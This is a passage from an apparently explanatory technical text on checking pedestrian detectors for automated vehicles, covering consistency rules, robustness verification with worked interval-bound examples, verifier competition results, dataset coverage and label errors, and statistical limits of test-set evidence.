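Engineers can write rules that every correct output obeys, even if they can't define a pedestrian. One rule is that an object should keep its class from one moment to the next. In Tempe, the outputs broke this rule repeatedly within four and a half seconds. Another rule is that a pedestrian's height in the image should be consistent with their distance. A person of height H at distance Z appears about f·H/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, someone 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels tall at 20 metres. If the lidar measures 20 metres and the detector draws a box 400 pixels tall around a pedestrian, the box implies a height of eight metres, which is impossible for a person.

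*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger set of such rules, which accompanies 22 driving videos. Each box in the videos can carry any of 41 labels for the road user, its action and its location, and the 243 rules define which combinations of labels are possible. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move.

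Six models trained on the videos broke at least one rule in at least 89 per cent of their predictions, at every confidence threshold tested. One model labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. A prediction counts as a violation if it breaks just one of the 243 rules, so the percentage overstates how badly the models did. Some of the dataset's own labels also broke the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues point to newer models that satisfy such rules by construction and perform better as a result.

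A vehicle can check these rules on every frame as it drives because the checks do not require correct labels. Engineers search for failures with metamorphic tests, which rely on similar relations between outputs. But the rules test only whether outputs are plausible and consistent, and such outputs can still be wrong. For example, a detector that never draws a box breaks no rule about the labels or sizes of boxes.

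### Requirements taken from human eyesight

Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues base requirements on what people can recognise. To decide how much blur a detector should tolerate, a team shows people increasingly blurred images and finds the level at which they begin to make more mistakes. The detector must then handle blur up to that level. The team can require its output to stay correct, or only to stay the same as it was for the clear image. The second requirement does not need a label.

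This approach uses people's ability to recognise a pedestrian without asking them to explain it. But it needs new experiments for each type of degradation, and human eyesight can be too low a standard. In the Tempe recordings, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible on the forward cameras only about two seconds before impact. A system could have met a requirement based on what people can see in those camera images without detecting her any earlier than that.

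Teams check such requirements by testing a sample of degraded images. To prove that a property holds for every altered image, they need to define the set of alterations mathematically.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if its predicted class stays the same for every input within distance e of x. With the usual measure of distance, this means that

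class(f_w(x′)) = class(f_w(x)) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ e for every i,

where xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. At e = 1/255, each value can go up or down by one of its 256 levels. Much of the interest in this property comes from adversarial examples, images that someone has altered very slightly to make a network fail.

Testing every altered image is out of the question. Even if each value could only go down one level, stay the same or go up one level, an image with 3,072 values would have 3^3072 variants. Verifiers instead calculate limits on the output that hold for all of the variants at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, uses ranges instead of single numbers. A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

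h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₂ − 0.5h₁

The network predicts "pedestrian" if y is positive. For the input x = (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 0.4, so it predicts a pedestrian. The method computes the range of each quantity in turn to find out whether the prediction can change within distance e.

| Quantity | e = 0.1 | e = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
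| x₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.50 |
| h₂ | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Lower bound on y | 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.05 |
| True minimum of y | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At e = 0.1, y cannot fall below 0.10, which proves that the network predicts "pedestrian" for every input in the range. At e = 0.15, the bound is negative, so the method fails to prove this, even though y never falls below 0.10.

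The method fails because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. The bound combines the lowest value of h₂ with the highest value of h₁, but no input produces both, because h₂ is lowest when x₁ is 0.45 and h₁ is highest when x₁ is 0.75.

For this network, when e is at most 0.2, the calculated bound is 0.4 − 3e and the true minimum is 0.4 − 2e. The property holds for any e below 0.2, but the method can prove it only for e below about 0.133. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an early account of this research, calls this type of verification method sound but incomplete, meaning that everything it proves is true but it cannot prove every true property. Interval bounds are quick to calculate, so engineers can also use them in training to favour weights that make the property easier to prove.

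### How complete verifiers close the gap

Given enough time, a complete verifier will either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Most of the best ones use branch and bound. When a bound is too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases and calculate a new bound for each.

Splitting the range of x₁ once, at 0.60, is enough to prove the property in the example at e = 0.15. If x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.60, h₁ is at most 0.35 and h₂ is at least 0.20, so y is at least 0.025. If x₁ is between 0.60 and 0.75, h₁ is at most 0.50 and h₂ is at least 0.35, so y is at least 0.10. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds for the full range.

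An image has thousands of inputs, too many to split one by one, so verifiers for image networks usually split on the network's units instead. The unit h₁ is either off (equal to 0) or on (equal to x₁ − x₂). When it is off, y equals h₂ and is at least 0.20. When it is on, y simplifies to 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.10. The smaller bound, 0.10, is the true minimum of y. However, each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion cases.

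Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating tighter bounds, but no known method avoids them for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems made by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to find whether any assignment of values meets them all. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this quickly for every formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would provide one, which would be a major mathematical discovery.

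The same report shows how long verification can take, using six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5 per cent. For one network, it ran out of time on 14 per cent.

Training a network to be more robust can also make it less accurate. One of the networks, trained for e = 2/255, classified 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66 per cent. A network with the same architecture, trained for e = 8/255, classified 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could certify 35 per cent. The test images came from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Rivera-Landos and colleagues used to test PyTorch bugs.

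### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition runs every tool on hardware of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, when the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of them, about 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182.

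This success rate does not apply to neural networks in general, because the people who propose the problems also choose the networks, the size of e and the time limits, and they adjust the difficulty. Some left out images that a simple method could verify immediately. For a set based on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the proposers made the models shallower and narrower because the usual ones are so hard to verify. These smaller networks classified only about 60 per cent of their images correctly.

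The National Academies concluded in 2025 that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The 2026 competition did include a network with 138 million weights, but with only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to just one pixel. The closest match to a pedestrian detector was a modified YOLOv2 object detector, with the main part of the network replaced by a much smaller one and input images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another set of problems dealt with camera movement, which happens constantly in a vehicle, but covered only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

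Verifiers can have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. They list none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. It is easy to catch a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but much harder to catch a wrong proof. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, as the proof assistant does for Certigrad.

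Rounding, which left a gap in Certigrad's proof, also causes difficulties here, because different software may give different answers for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes.

### What a proof of robustness leaves open

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's output stays the same under small changes to chosen images. If a detector misses a man in a wheelchair and a verifier proves that it is locally robust at that image, then the detector also misses him in every altered version the proof covers. If the specification instead requires the output to match an annotator's label, the proof shows correct behavior only if that label is right.

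Most changes that matter on the road are also much larger than those in the proofs. At e = 8/255, each colour value can change by about 3 per cent of its full range. When a pedestrian takes one step, or a cloud covers the sun, many values change by far more. Even if a team verified all 10,000 images in its test set, it would still have no guarantee for the next frame its vehicle records.

Choosing a larger e does not solve this, because the property can then be wrong. Suppose two images show the same dark road, one with a woman in a dark coat and one without her. If the images differ by no more than 2e in any pixel value, the image halfway between them is within distance e of both. For a network that classifies both originals correctly, local robustness would require it to report a pedestrian in the halfway image and also to report none. No network can do both, so it must violate the property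 at at least one of the originals. At e = 8/255, this happens whenever the woman differs from the background by 16 levels or fewer.

Some competition problems use a second, image-generating network to describe more meaningful changes. In one set, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A perception network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the input distance. The combined network has only five inputs, and one of them, the distance, has a physical meaning. But the result covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that these resemble what a real camera records.

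### Specifying what the vehicle must do

Seshia and colleagues argue that engineers verifying a system with learned components should start by specifying the system's behaviour rather than defining "pedestrian" in pixels. For example, an emergency brake must stop the vehicle before it hits someone, and engineers can state this requirement exactly in terms of positions and speeds. They can then work out which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate.

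Other researchers specify a perception contract, a limit on how far the perception output may differ from the true situation. For example, suppose a vehicle travels at 14 m/s (50 km/h) towards a person standing in its lane. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. If perception and brakes together take half a second to respond, it travels another 7 metres, for a total of 21 metres. The contract requires perception to report an obstacle in the lane and to give its distance to within 2 metres. If the vehicle is set to brake when the reported distance falls to 23 metres, the true distance is at least 21 metres and the vehicle stops in time.

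This proof about the vehicle holds for any perception model that meets the contract. The contract doesn't include object classes, so a model that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle can still satisfy it. With the same calculation, engineers could have found on paper the problem with one of the design decisions in Tempe, a one-second delay before braking, without defining a pedestrian. At this speed, the delay adds 14 metres to the stopping distance, and the vehicle would hit the person.

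The contract replaces a vague goal for perception with a precise one. The model must report an obstacle whenever a person stands in the lane. Engineers still have to show that it does, and a person standing in the lane is as hard to define in pixels as before. They therefore test this requirement on recordings for which they know where the people were, and the result depends on the quality of those recordings and their labels.

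## Gaps and errors in the training data

Training and test images usually come from the same pool, so the two sets often have the same gaps. Burton (2022) explains in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that software safety methods are poorly suited to finding the errors these gaps cause.

### How averaging turns a gap into an error

A slice is a subset of the data defined by a property, such as night scenes or wheelchair users. If a team divides its training examples into slices that do not overlap, the average loss becomes

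L(w) = Σₛ (nₛ/n) Lₛ(w),

where nₛ is the number of examples in slice s, n the total and Lₛ the average loss within the slice. Each slice counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose 50 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians use wheelchairs, so their average loss is multiplied by 0.0005 in the overall loss. A change to the model's weights would lower the loss by 0.001 for everyone else, but would also lower the model's confidence for wheelchair users from 0.9 to 0.2. Their loss would rise by 1.5, which adds 0.00075 to the overall loss, while the improvement for everyone else subtracts about 0.001. The overall loss falls, so the new weights score better in a correct training program, even though the detector now misses wheelchair users at any threshold above 0.2.

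A large network can often avoid this trade-off because it has enough weights to fit the 50 examples as well. But it may simply memorise those 50 people, which does little to help it recognise other wheelchair users.

If the data contain no wheelchair users, nₛ is zero and the term disappears, so the loss doesn't depend on whether the detector finds them. Its response to them is a side effect of what it learned from examples of other people. It may still find them, since a person in a wheelchair has a head and shoulders like anyone else.

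The severity weights described earlier can make a rare slice count for more, but they can't help a slice with no examples, because there is no loss to multiply. The National Academies recommend setting separate accuracy targets for each scenario and engineering the training data to meet them.

Even carefully planned datasets contain few examples of rare combinations. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving data in which 84 per cent of the material comes from daytime, 9 per cent comes from night, and 5 per cent shows roads with snow or ice. The researchers matched these proportions to real-world driving, which is sensible for measuring average performance. But if darkness and snow or ice occur independently, only 0.45 per cent of the data shows both. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a team would have to label about 440,000 pedestrians to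 expect one wheelchair user on a snowy or icy road at night.

### Counting combinations

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operational design domain. To measure it, engineers list the factors that could affect the detector and divide each into a few values. A list for pedestrians might have eight factors: light, weather, road surface, type of street, body size, clothing, posture and how much of the person is hidden. With five values each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) describes building a test set from every combination of such factors as infeasible.

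Engineers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each factor to appear at least once with every value of every other factor. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, or 700 in total. One labelled pedestrian covers 28 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen examples can cover them all.

The general measure is t-way coverage,

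CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|,

where Uₜ is the set of all valid combinations of t values from different factors and Dₜ is the set of those that occur in the dataset D. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with a table of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three features with two values each. The table contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so its pairwise coverage is 0.83. One missing pair is an animal with hair that does not bear live young, and the other is an ocean animal that does not bear live young. Both exist, as the platypus and the sea turtle show.

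The case for testing pairs of factors comes from ordinary software. NIST, the US standards institute, found that one or two parameters caused most of the failures it examined, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Whether a learned detector fits this pattern has to be tested separately.

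Pairwise coverage can miss a combination of three values. A dataset might include people in dark coats at night, people in dark coats in the rain, and rain at night, but nobody in a dark coat on a rainy night. Covering all triples of the eight factors would require 7,000 combinations instead of 700.

The result also depends on how engineers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes about testing models that answer questions about images. If a team treats weather as one factor with 25 values, such as "heavy rain" and "light fog", pairing these with five levels of daylight requires 125 combinations. If the team instead splits weather into five types and five intensities, pairwise coverage requires only 75. Either dataset could achieve 100 per cent pairwise coverage, but the second might not include heavy rain at dusk.

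One test case is enough to expose a fault that occurs whenever a program receives a certain combination of inputs, but one training example of that combination may barely affect a learned model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination appears in the training data. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms on one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. A team can count examples to find which combinations are rare in its data, but it can't tell from the counts how much they will reduce the model's performance.

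### Does low coverage predict errors?

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its stroke density, and the image's region on a map produced by a second network that compresses images.

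At a rotation of 30 degrees, the classifier recognised 76 per cent of the images whose pairs of values all occurred in the training data, but only 51 per cent of those with at least one new pair. New pairs were therefore a sign of harder images, but only 375 of the 10,000 images had one. At 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images still had no new pairs, and the classifier recognised only 21 per cent of these.

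This happened because the list of factors did not include rotation, and the map captured rotation only in part. In early experiments without the map, coverage showed no correlation with error. A dataset can thus score well on coverage but lack the variation that makes the model fail.

Lanus and Freeman describe a way to find out which listed factors matter. For each combination, engineers train a new model on data that leaves it out, then compare the model's results on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day affected both the share of aircraft the model found and the share of its detections that were correct. The season affected only the share of aircraft found, and one measure of camera angle affected neither share. The method needs many training runs and can test only recorded factors.

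### Situations and driving logs

Situation coverage applies the idea of code coverage to the circumstances a vehicle may encounter. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) use it for degraded cameras in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They sort the causes of degradation into five groups, such as wear and environment, and build a grid of possible states for each. The grid for everyday use has 108 cells, covering combinations of lens scratches, obstructions, contaminants and other problems.

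Each cell can then become part of a requirement. In their example, the detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away under all conditions in a given cell. The researchers report no test results for the proposal, and it is hard to scale. Each group has its own grid, so combinations across groups, such as lens scratches in low light, are left out. A single grid for all five groups would include them but would have about 81 million cells. The researchers leave which cells to test first to future work.

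High situation coverage does not guarantee that the situations are realistic. In simulations from *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), agents that moved at random achieved high coverage because they behaved differently in every run. Agents that planned or learned scored higher than the random agents only when there were five of them.

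Engineers can check what real recordings contain by mapping driving logs onto the operational design domain. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) took the GPS positions from two public datasets and looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. They found only four roundabouts in nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 urban scenes from Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded by a truck in Bavaria. Within 10 kilometres of central Darmstadt, where they planned to record, they found 49 tram crossings and 33 roundabouts that trucks can use. The Darmstadt figures count places where a truck could be sent to record, not places it has already recorded.

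This method works well for anything with a fixed position, but Kroth and colleagues note that teams can't use it to plan for temporary roadworks or to anticipate which road users will be present. A team can use a map to send a camera vehicle to a school crossing, but must still wait for children to appear.

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represented traffic scenes as graphs in which the nodes are road users and the links show who is following, beside or facing whom. They searched for 18 typical patterns in 17,000 real scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset and 2,050 scenes they had generated in the CARLA simulator. One pattern, in which a vehicle leaves its lane at an intersection, occurred in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes and 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. A team that relied on those simulations would have had very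 little data on this common situation.

Together, the 18 patterns covered 62 per cent of the nodes, so many road users were in arrangements that the list did not describe. This kind of measurement can reveal gaps in the list itself. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of metric. One measures how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the other measures how much of the driving data the scenario categories cover. A low score on the second means that the vehicles have recorded something that fits no existing category. Neither type can detect a situation that is missing from both the list and the recordings.

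### Errors in the labels

Even when an image is in the dataset, wrong labels can train the detector incorrectly. Annotators overlook people who appear small, dark or partly hidden. They also disagree about unclear cases, such as a reflection in a shop window, and about whether a box should enclose the whole body or only the visible part. In videos, they often label some frames and let software fill in the boxes between them, which puts a box in the wrong place when someone suddenly stops. If a model generates the initial boxes, a tired annotator may not add the ones it missed.

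How much damage this does depends on where the errors fall. Suppose annotators leave out a share q of a certain kind of pedestrian, and the model cannot distinguish the people they labelled from those they missed. If it assigns all of them probability p, its average cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − q) ln p − q ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1 − q. If annotators miss 10 per cent of pedestrians at random, the best confidence is 0.9, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still draws the boxes. If they miss 60 per cent of people in dark clothes at night, the best confidence for that group is 0.4. The detector then draws no box around any of them, including the 40 per cent that the annotators labelled correctly.

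The overall label error rate can therefore look harmless when the errors are concentrated in one slice of the data. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation for a set of data-checking tools, also distinguishes random noise, which averages out in a large dataset, from systematic bias, which does not.

Test sets also contain label errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions. Crowd workers then reviewed the flagged examples and confirmed that about half were mislabelled. The paper estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.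 These are lower bounds because the workers did not review every example.

That study dealt with class labels for whole examples, but a detector also needs a box for every object. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang et al., 2022) reports at least one missing box in over 70 per cent of the validation scenes in a public driving dataset from Lyft. Each scene contains many objects over many frames, so the share of missing boxes was far lower. Still, if the detector finds a person the annotators missed, the test counts the correct box as a false alarm.

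### Measured gaps in pedestrian detection

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eight pedestrian detectors from the research literature on real street images. They added labels that the datasets lacked, including about 20,000 for age and 16,000 for gender. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Differences between men and women were significant at night.

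The gap for children may come from too few examples in the training data, from children's smaller size, or from both. With the camera from the earlier height calculation, a child 1.1 metres tall appears 55 pixels tall at 20 metres, compared with 85 pixels for an adult of 1.7 metres. A team can separate the two causes by comparing children and adults who appear at the same size in the image. If the gap remains, more or better examples of children may help. If it disappears, the team may need a higher-resolution camera.

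Cicchino (2022), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the crash records of vehicles with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. The system was associated with a 25 to 27 per cent lower risk of hitting a pedestrian, but she found no evidence that it worked in the dark without street lighting. Crash records are not enough to determine whether the detector, the sensors or the braking rules were responsible for this difference.

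### How engineers look for gaps

Data requirements like those of Kuwajima and colleagues are the earliest check. The National Academies want these requirements to state how much data each component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, and suggest that several teams write them independently and compare the results. If only one team has thought of wheelchair users, the comparison will reveal the omission, but it won't reveal a factor that every team forgot. Checklists can help somewhat with finding such factors. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* presents CV-HAZOP, a list of more than 1,000 visual hazards that a test set might need to include.

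Once the data arrive, schema tests check the form of each record, such as whether every bounding box lies inside its image, whether each class name is on the list of allowed classes, and whether every image has a time and place. These tests catch corrupted files and failed exports, but a correctly formed record may still label a pedestrian as a lamp post.

Balance tests count how many examples each class or condition has, and coverage tests look for missing combinations. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows objectives from the European aviation regulator EASA, compares the distribution of the data with the operational domain before checking the combinations, because data added to correct the distribution would make an earlier check of the combinations out of date. All these tests depend on recorded attributes. If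 people are labelled only as "pedestrian", a dataset can do very well on a count of pedestrians and still contain no wheelchair users. Li and colleagues could measure the gap for children only after they had labelled people's ages.

To audit labels, a second person can annotate a random sample of images without seeing the first set of boxes. This estimates the overall error rate but finds few of the individual errors in a large dataset. Teams can find more by reviewing the examples where a trained model disagrees most strongly with the labels. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert and colleagues (2024) ranked boxes this way, using their loss. On public test sets, up to 71.5 per cent of the cases they flagged were real label errors.

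Ranking labels by how much the model disagrees with them works least well for the systematic errors that do the most harm. A model trained on labels that omit most people in dark clothes learns to omit them too, so its predictions match the faulty labels and the auditor has no reason to check them. A second annotator with the same instructions may repeat the mistake. Auditors are more likely to find such errors by using a different source of evidence, such as lidar points or a later frame in which the person walks under a street lamp.

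Automatic slice discovery looks for groups of images that nobody has named and on which a model performs poorly. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images lie close together. A clustering algorithm then searches for groups with unusually many errors, and an engineer looks at the images to work out what they share, which might be that they mostly show people behind wet windscreens. A related tool, in DataEval's *How to detect undersampled data subsets*, picks out images with few similar neighbours, so it can find sparse regions before anyone measures the detector's errors.

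These methods can find factors that are missing from the list, but not reliably. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested a discovery method on 1,235 slices where a model was known to do badly. The method correctly identified 36 per cent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A method can miss a slice if the embedding does not capture the property that defines it, or if the slice has too few examples to form a cluster. It also needs correct labels to recognise errors. If the dataset contains no wheelchair users, these methods cannot show that the model fails on them.

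When engineers find a weak slice, they usually collect more examples of it. Gladisch and colleagues use coverage to decide what to collect next, and Lanus and Freeman report an experiment that tested this kind of selection. Researchers retrained an image model with a few pictures from a new region, chosen because they contained combinations missing from the original data. The model became more accurate than one retrained with the same number of randomly chosen pictures. For situations that are rare or dangerous to record, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose generating synthetic images to meet the requirements, although someone has to know what the images should show.

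Vehicles on the road can supply examples of things that nobody listed or recorded, such as a person on a new type of mobility scooter. Engineers can add these examples to the training data only if something flags them, such as a driver braking suddenly or the lidar detecting an object that the camera model missed. If both the camera model and the lidar miss the rider, and the rider gets out of the way, the vehicle's log looks like one from an empty street.

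## What a test score shows about unseen images

Suppose a team has filled the gaps it knows about in its data and corrected the labels it could. It trains the detector, which then detects 97 per cent of the pedestrians in the held-out test set. The vehicle will never encounter those exact images, so the score is useful only as evidence of how the detector will perform on other images.

### True error and test error

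To keep the mathematics simple, treat each pedestrian as one trial, in which the detector either finds the person or misses them. The true error of a model f is the probability that it gives a wrong output for a new example from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive:

R(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y).

The test error R̂(f) is the share of wrong outputs among the n test examples. The training error is the same measure computed on the training examples.

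Nobody can calculate the true error directly, because that would require knowing the probability of every input the vehicle might receive. Burton points out that engineers can never fully describe these probabilities for a system as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate they measure only approximates the rate in operation.

### Why a perfect fit proves little

A low training error does not imply a low true error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this with the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label with one chosen at random from the ten classes, so a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained standard networks on the result.

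| Network and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, real labels, with measures against memorising | 100% | 89% |
| Inception, real labels, without them | 100% | 86% |
| Simple fully connected network, real labels, without them | 100% | 52% |
| Inception, random labels, without them | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the network memorised every random label and then did no better than guessing on the test images. Training took only slightly longer than with real labels and required no changes to the settings. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels.

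The training program worked as intended in every row. Even with real labels, three networks that fitted their training data perfectly had accuracies ranging from 52 to 89 per cent on new images.

The two measures against memorising, training on randomly cropped copies of the images and penalising large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy by about three points, but the network also did well without them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

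### Guarantees without a test set

Learning theory offers bounds on the true error that need only the training data. The simplest one counts the models that training could have produced. If there are N of them, then with probability 1 − δ every one satisfies

R(f) ≤ training error + √(ln(N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The Inception network in the table has 1,649,402 weights. If each takes up 32 bits, they have about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the square root comes to about 19, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 1,900 per cent.

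A more refined bound replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random labels. The experiment suggests that this complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for many networks, so this bound also allows an error rate of 100 per cent.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is evidence against the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of all those settings. A simple class of models could not have fitted random labels, so the training error would have stayed high.

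Newer bounds depend on the particular network that training produced, for example on its compressed size. If the network compresses to k bits, k replaces the 53 million in the formula above. Guaranteeing an error of at most 20 per cent from 50,000 images would then require a network that classifies all of them correctly and compresses to about 700 bytes. Researchers have used these newer methods to get error bounds below 100 per cent for some image networks, but the bounds are usually much looser than an estimate from a test set.

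### What a held-out test set guarantees

A test set gives a much better guarantee because the team fixes the weights before it uses the test images. Each image is then a fresh trial with the same probability of error, like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. For n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test error is likely to fall from the true error:

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

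Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For 10,000 images, t is 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95 per cent confidence. If the detector misses 3 per cent of the pedestrians in the test, its true miss rate should be between 1.6 and 4.4 per cent. The confidence level means that if many teams each drew their own test set, at least 95 per cent of them would get an interval that contains the true rate.

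This formula does not include the number of weights or the quality of the code. The guarantee holds even if the detector's training program had a bug, as long as the vehicle computes the same function that the team tested.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so its margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. At a measured miss rate of 3 per cent, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.4. Even that is far too wide to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

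For such low rates, engineers can work out how many pedestrians the detector would have to find in a row. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses among n independent pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this falls below 5 per cent, the team can rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. This requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

By the statistical rule of three, if a detector misses none of n independent pedestrians, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, the detector must find about 30,000 independent pedestrians without missing any.

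If the detector misses one person, the test must include about 47,000 people. A good detector can fail the test by bad luck. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 per cent chance of finding all 30,000 people. A team that expects to pass therefore has to plan for a larger test.

These calculations also assume that the test images match conditions on the road and that the test labels are right, though auditors have found errors in the labels.

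### Thirty frames of the same person

The trials must also be independent, but a camera records the same person many times. If the detector misses a woman in one frame because her coat blends into a hedge, it will probably miss her in the next frame too.

Suppose a test set has m frames of each pedestrian, and the outcomes for any two frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ. The average over n such frames is then only as precise as an average over

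n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 30 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 24.2. A test set of 30,000 frames is therefore worth about 1,240 independent ones. If the detector makes no mistakes on it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Filming each person for longer hardly helps, because at this correlation even an endless recording of one pedestrian gives no more information than 1.25 independent frames. The team needs about 24,000 different people, and they should not all be filmed on the same street on the same afternoon, since people in one recording share the weather, the light and any dirt on the lens.

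Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much test conclusions depend on what is counted as one independent sample. They trained lidar detectors for cars on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. The detectors discard uncertain boxes, and they tested whether the share of wrong boxes among the rest stayed below a set limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 were conclusive when they counted every frame as independent, but only five were when they counted each continuous recording as one unit.

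The 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set come from 150 scenes. To show that the share of wrong boxes is below 1 per cent, Patel and Jung needed at least 299 recordings to select a threshold for discarding boxes and another 368 to test it at a stricter confidence level. These minimums assume that no recording contains a wrong box. Their results concern false detections of cars, but the same arithmetic applies to missed pedestrians.

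If a team splits correlated frames at random, one frame may end up in the training set and the next, taken half a second later, in the test set. The detector can then score well by memorising a person who appears in both sets. Splitting the data by recording prevents this, although two recordings from the same drive may still have a lot in common.

### Choosing a model by its test score

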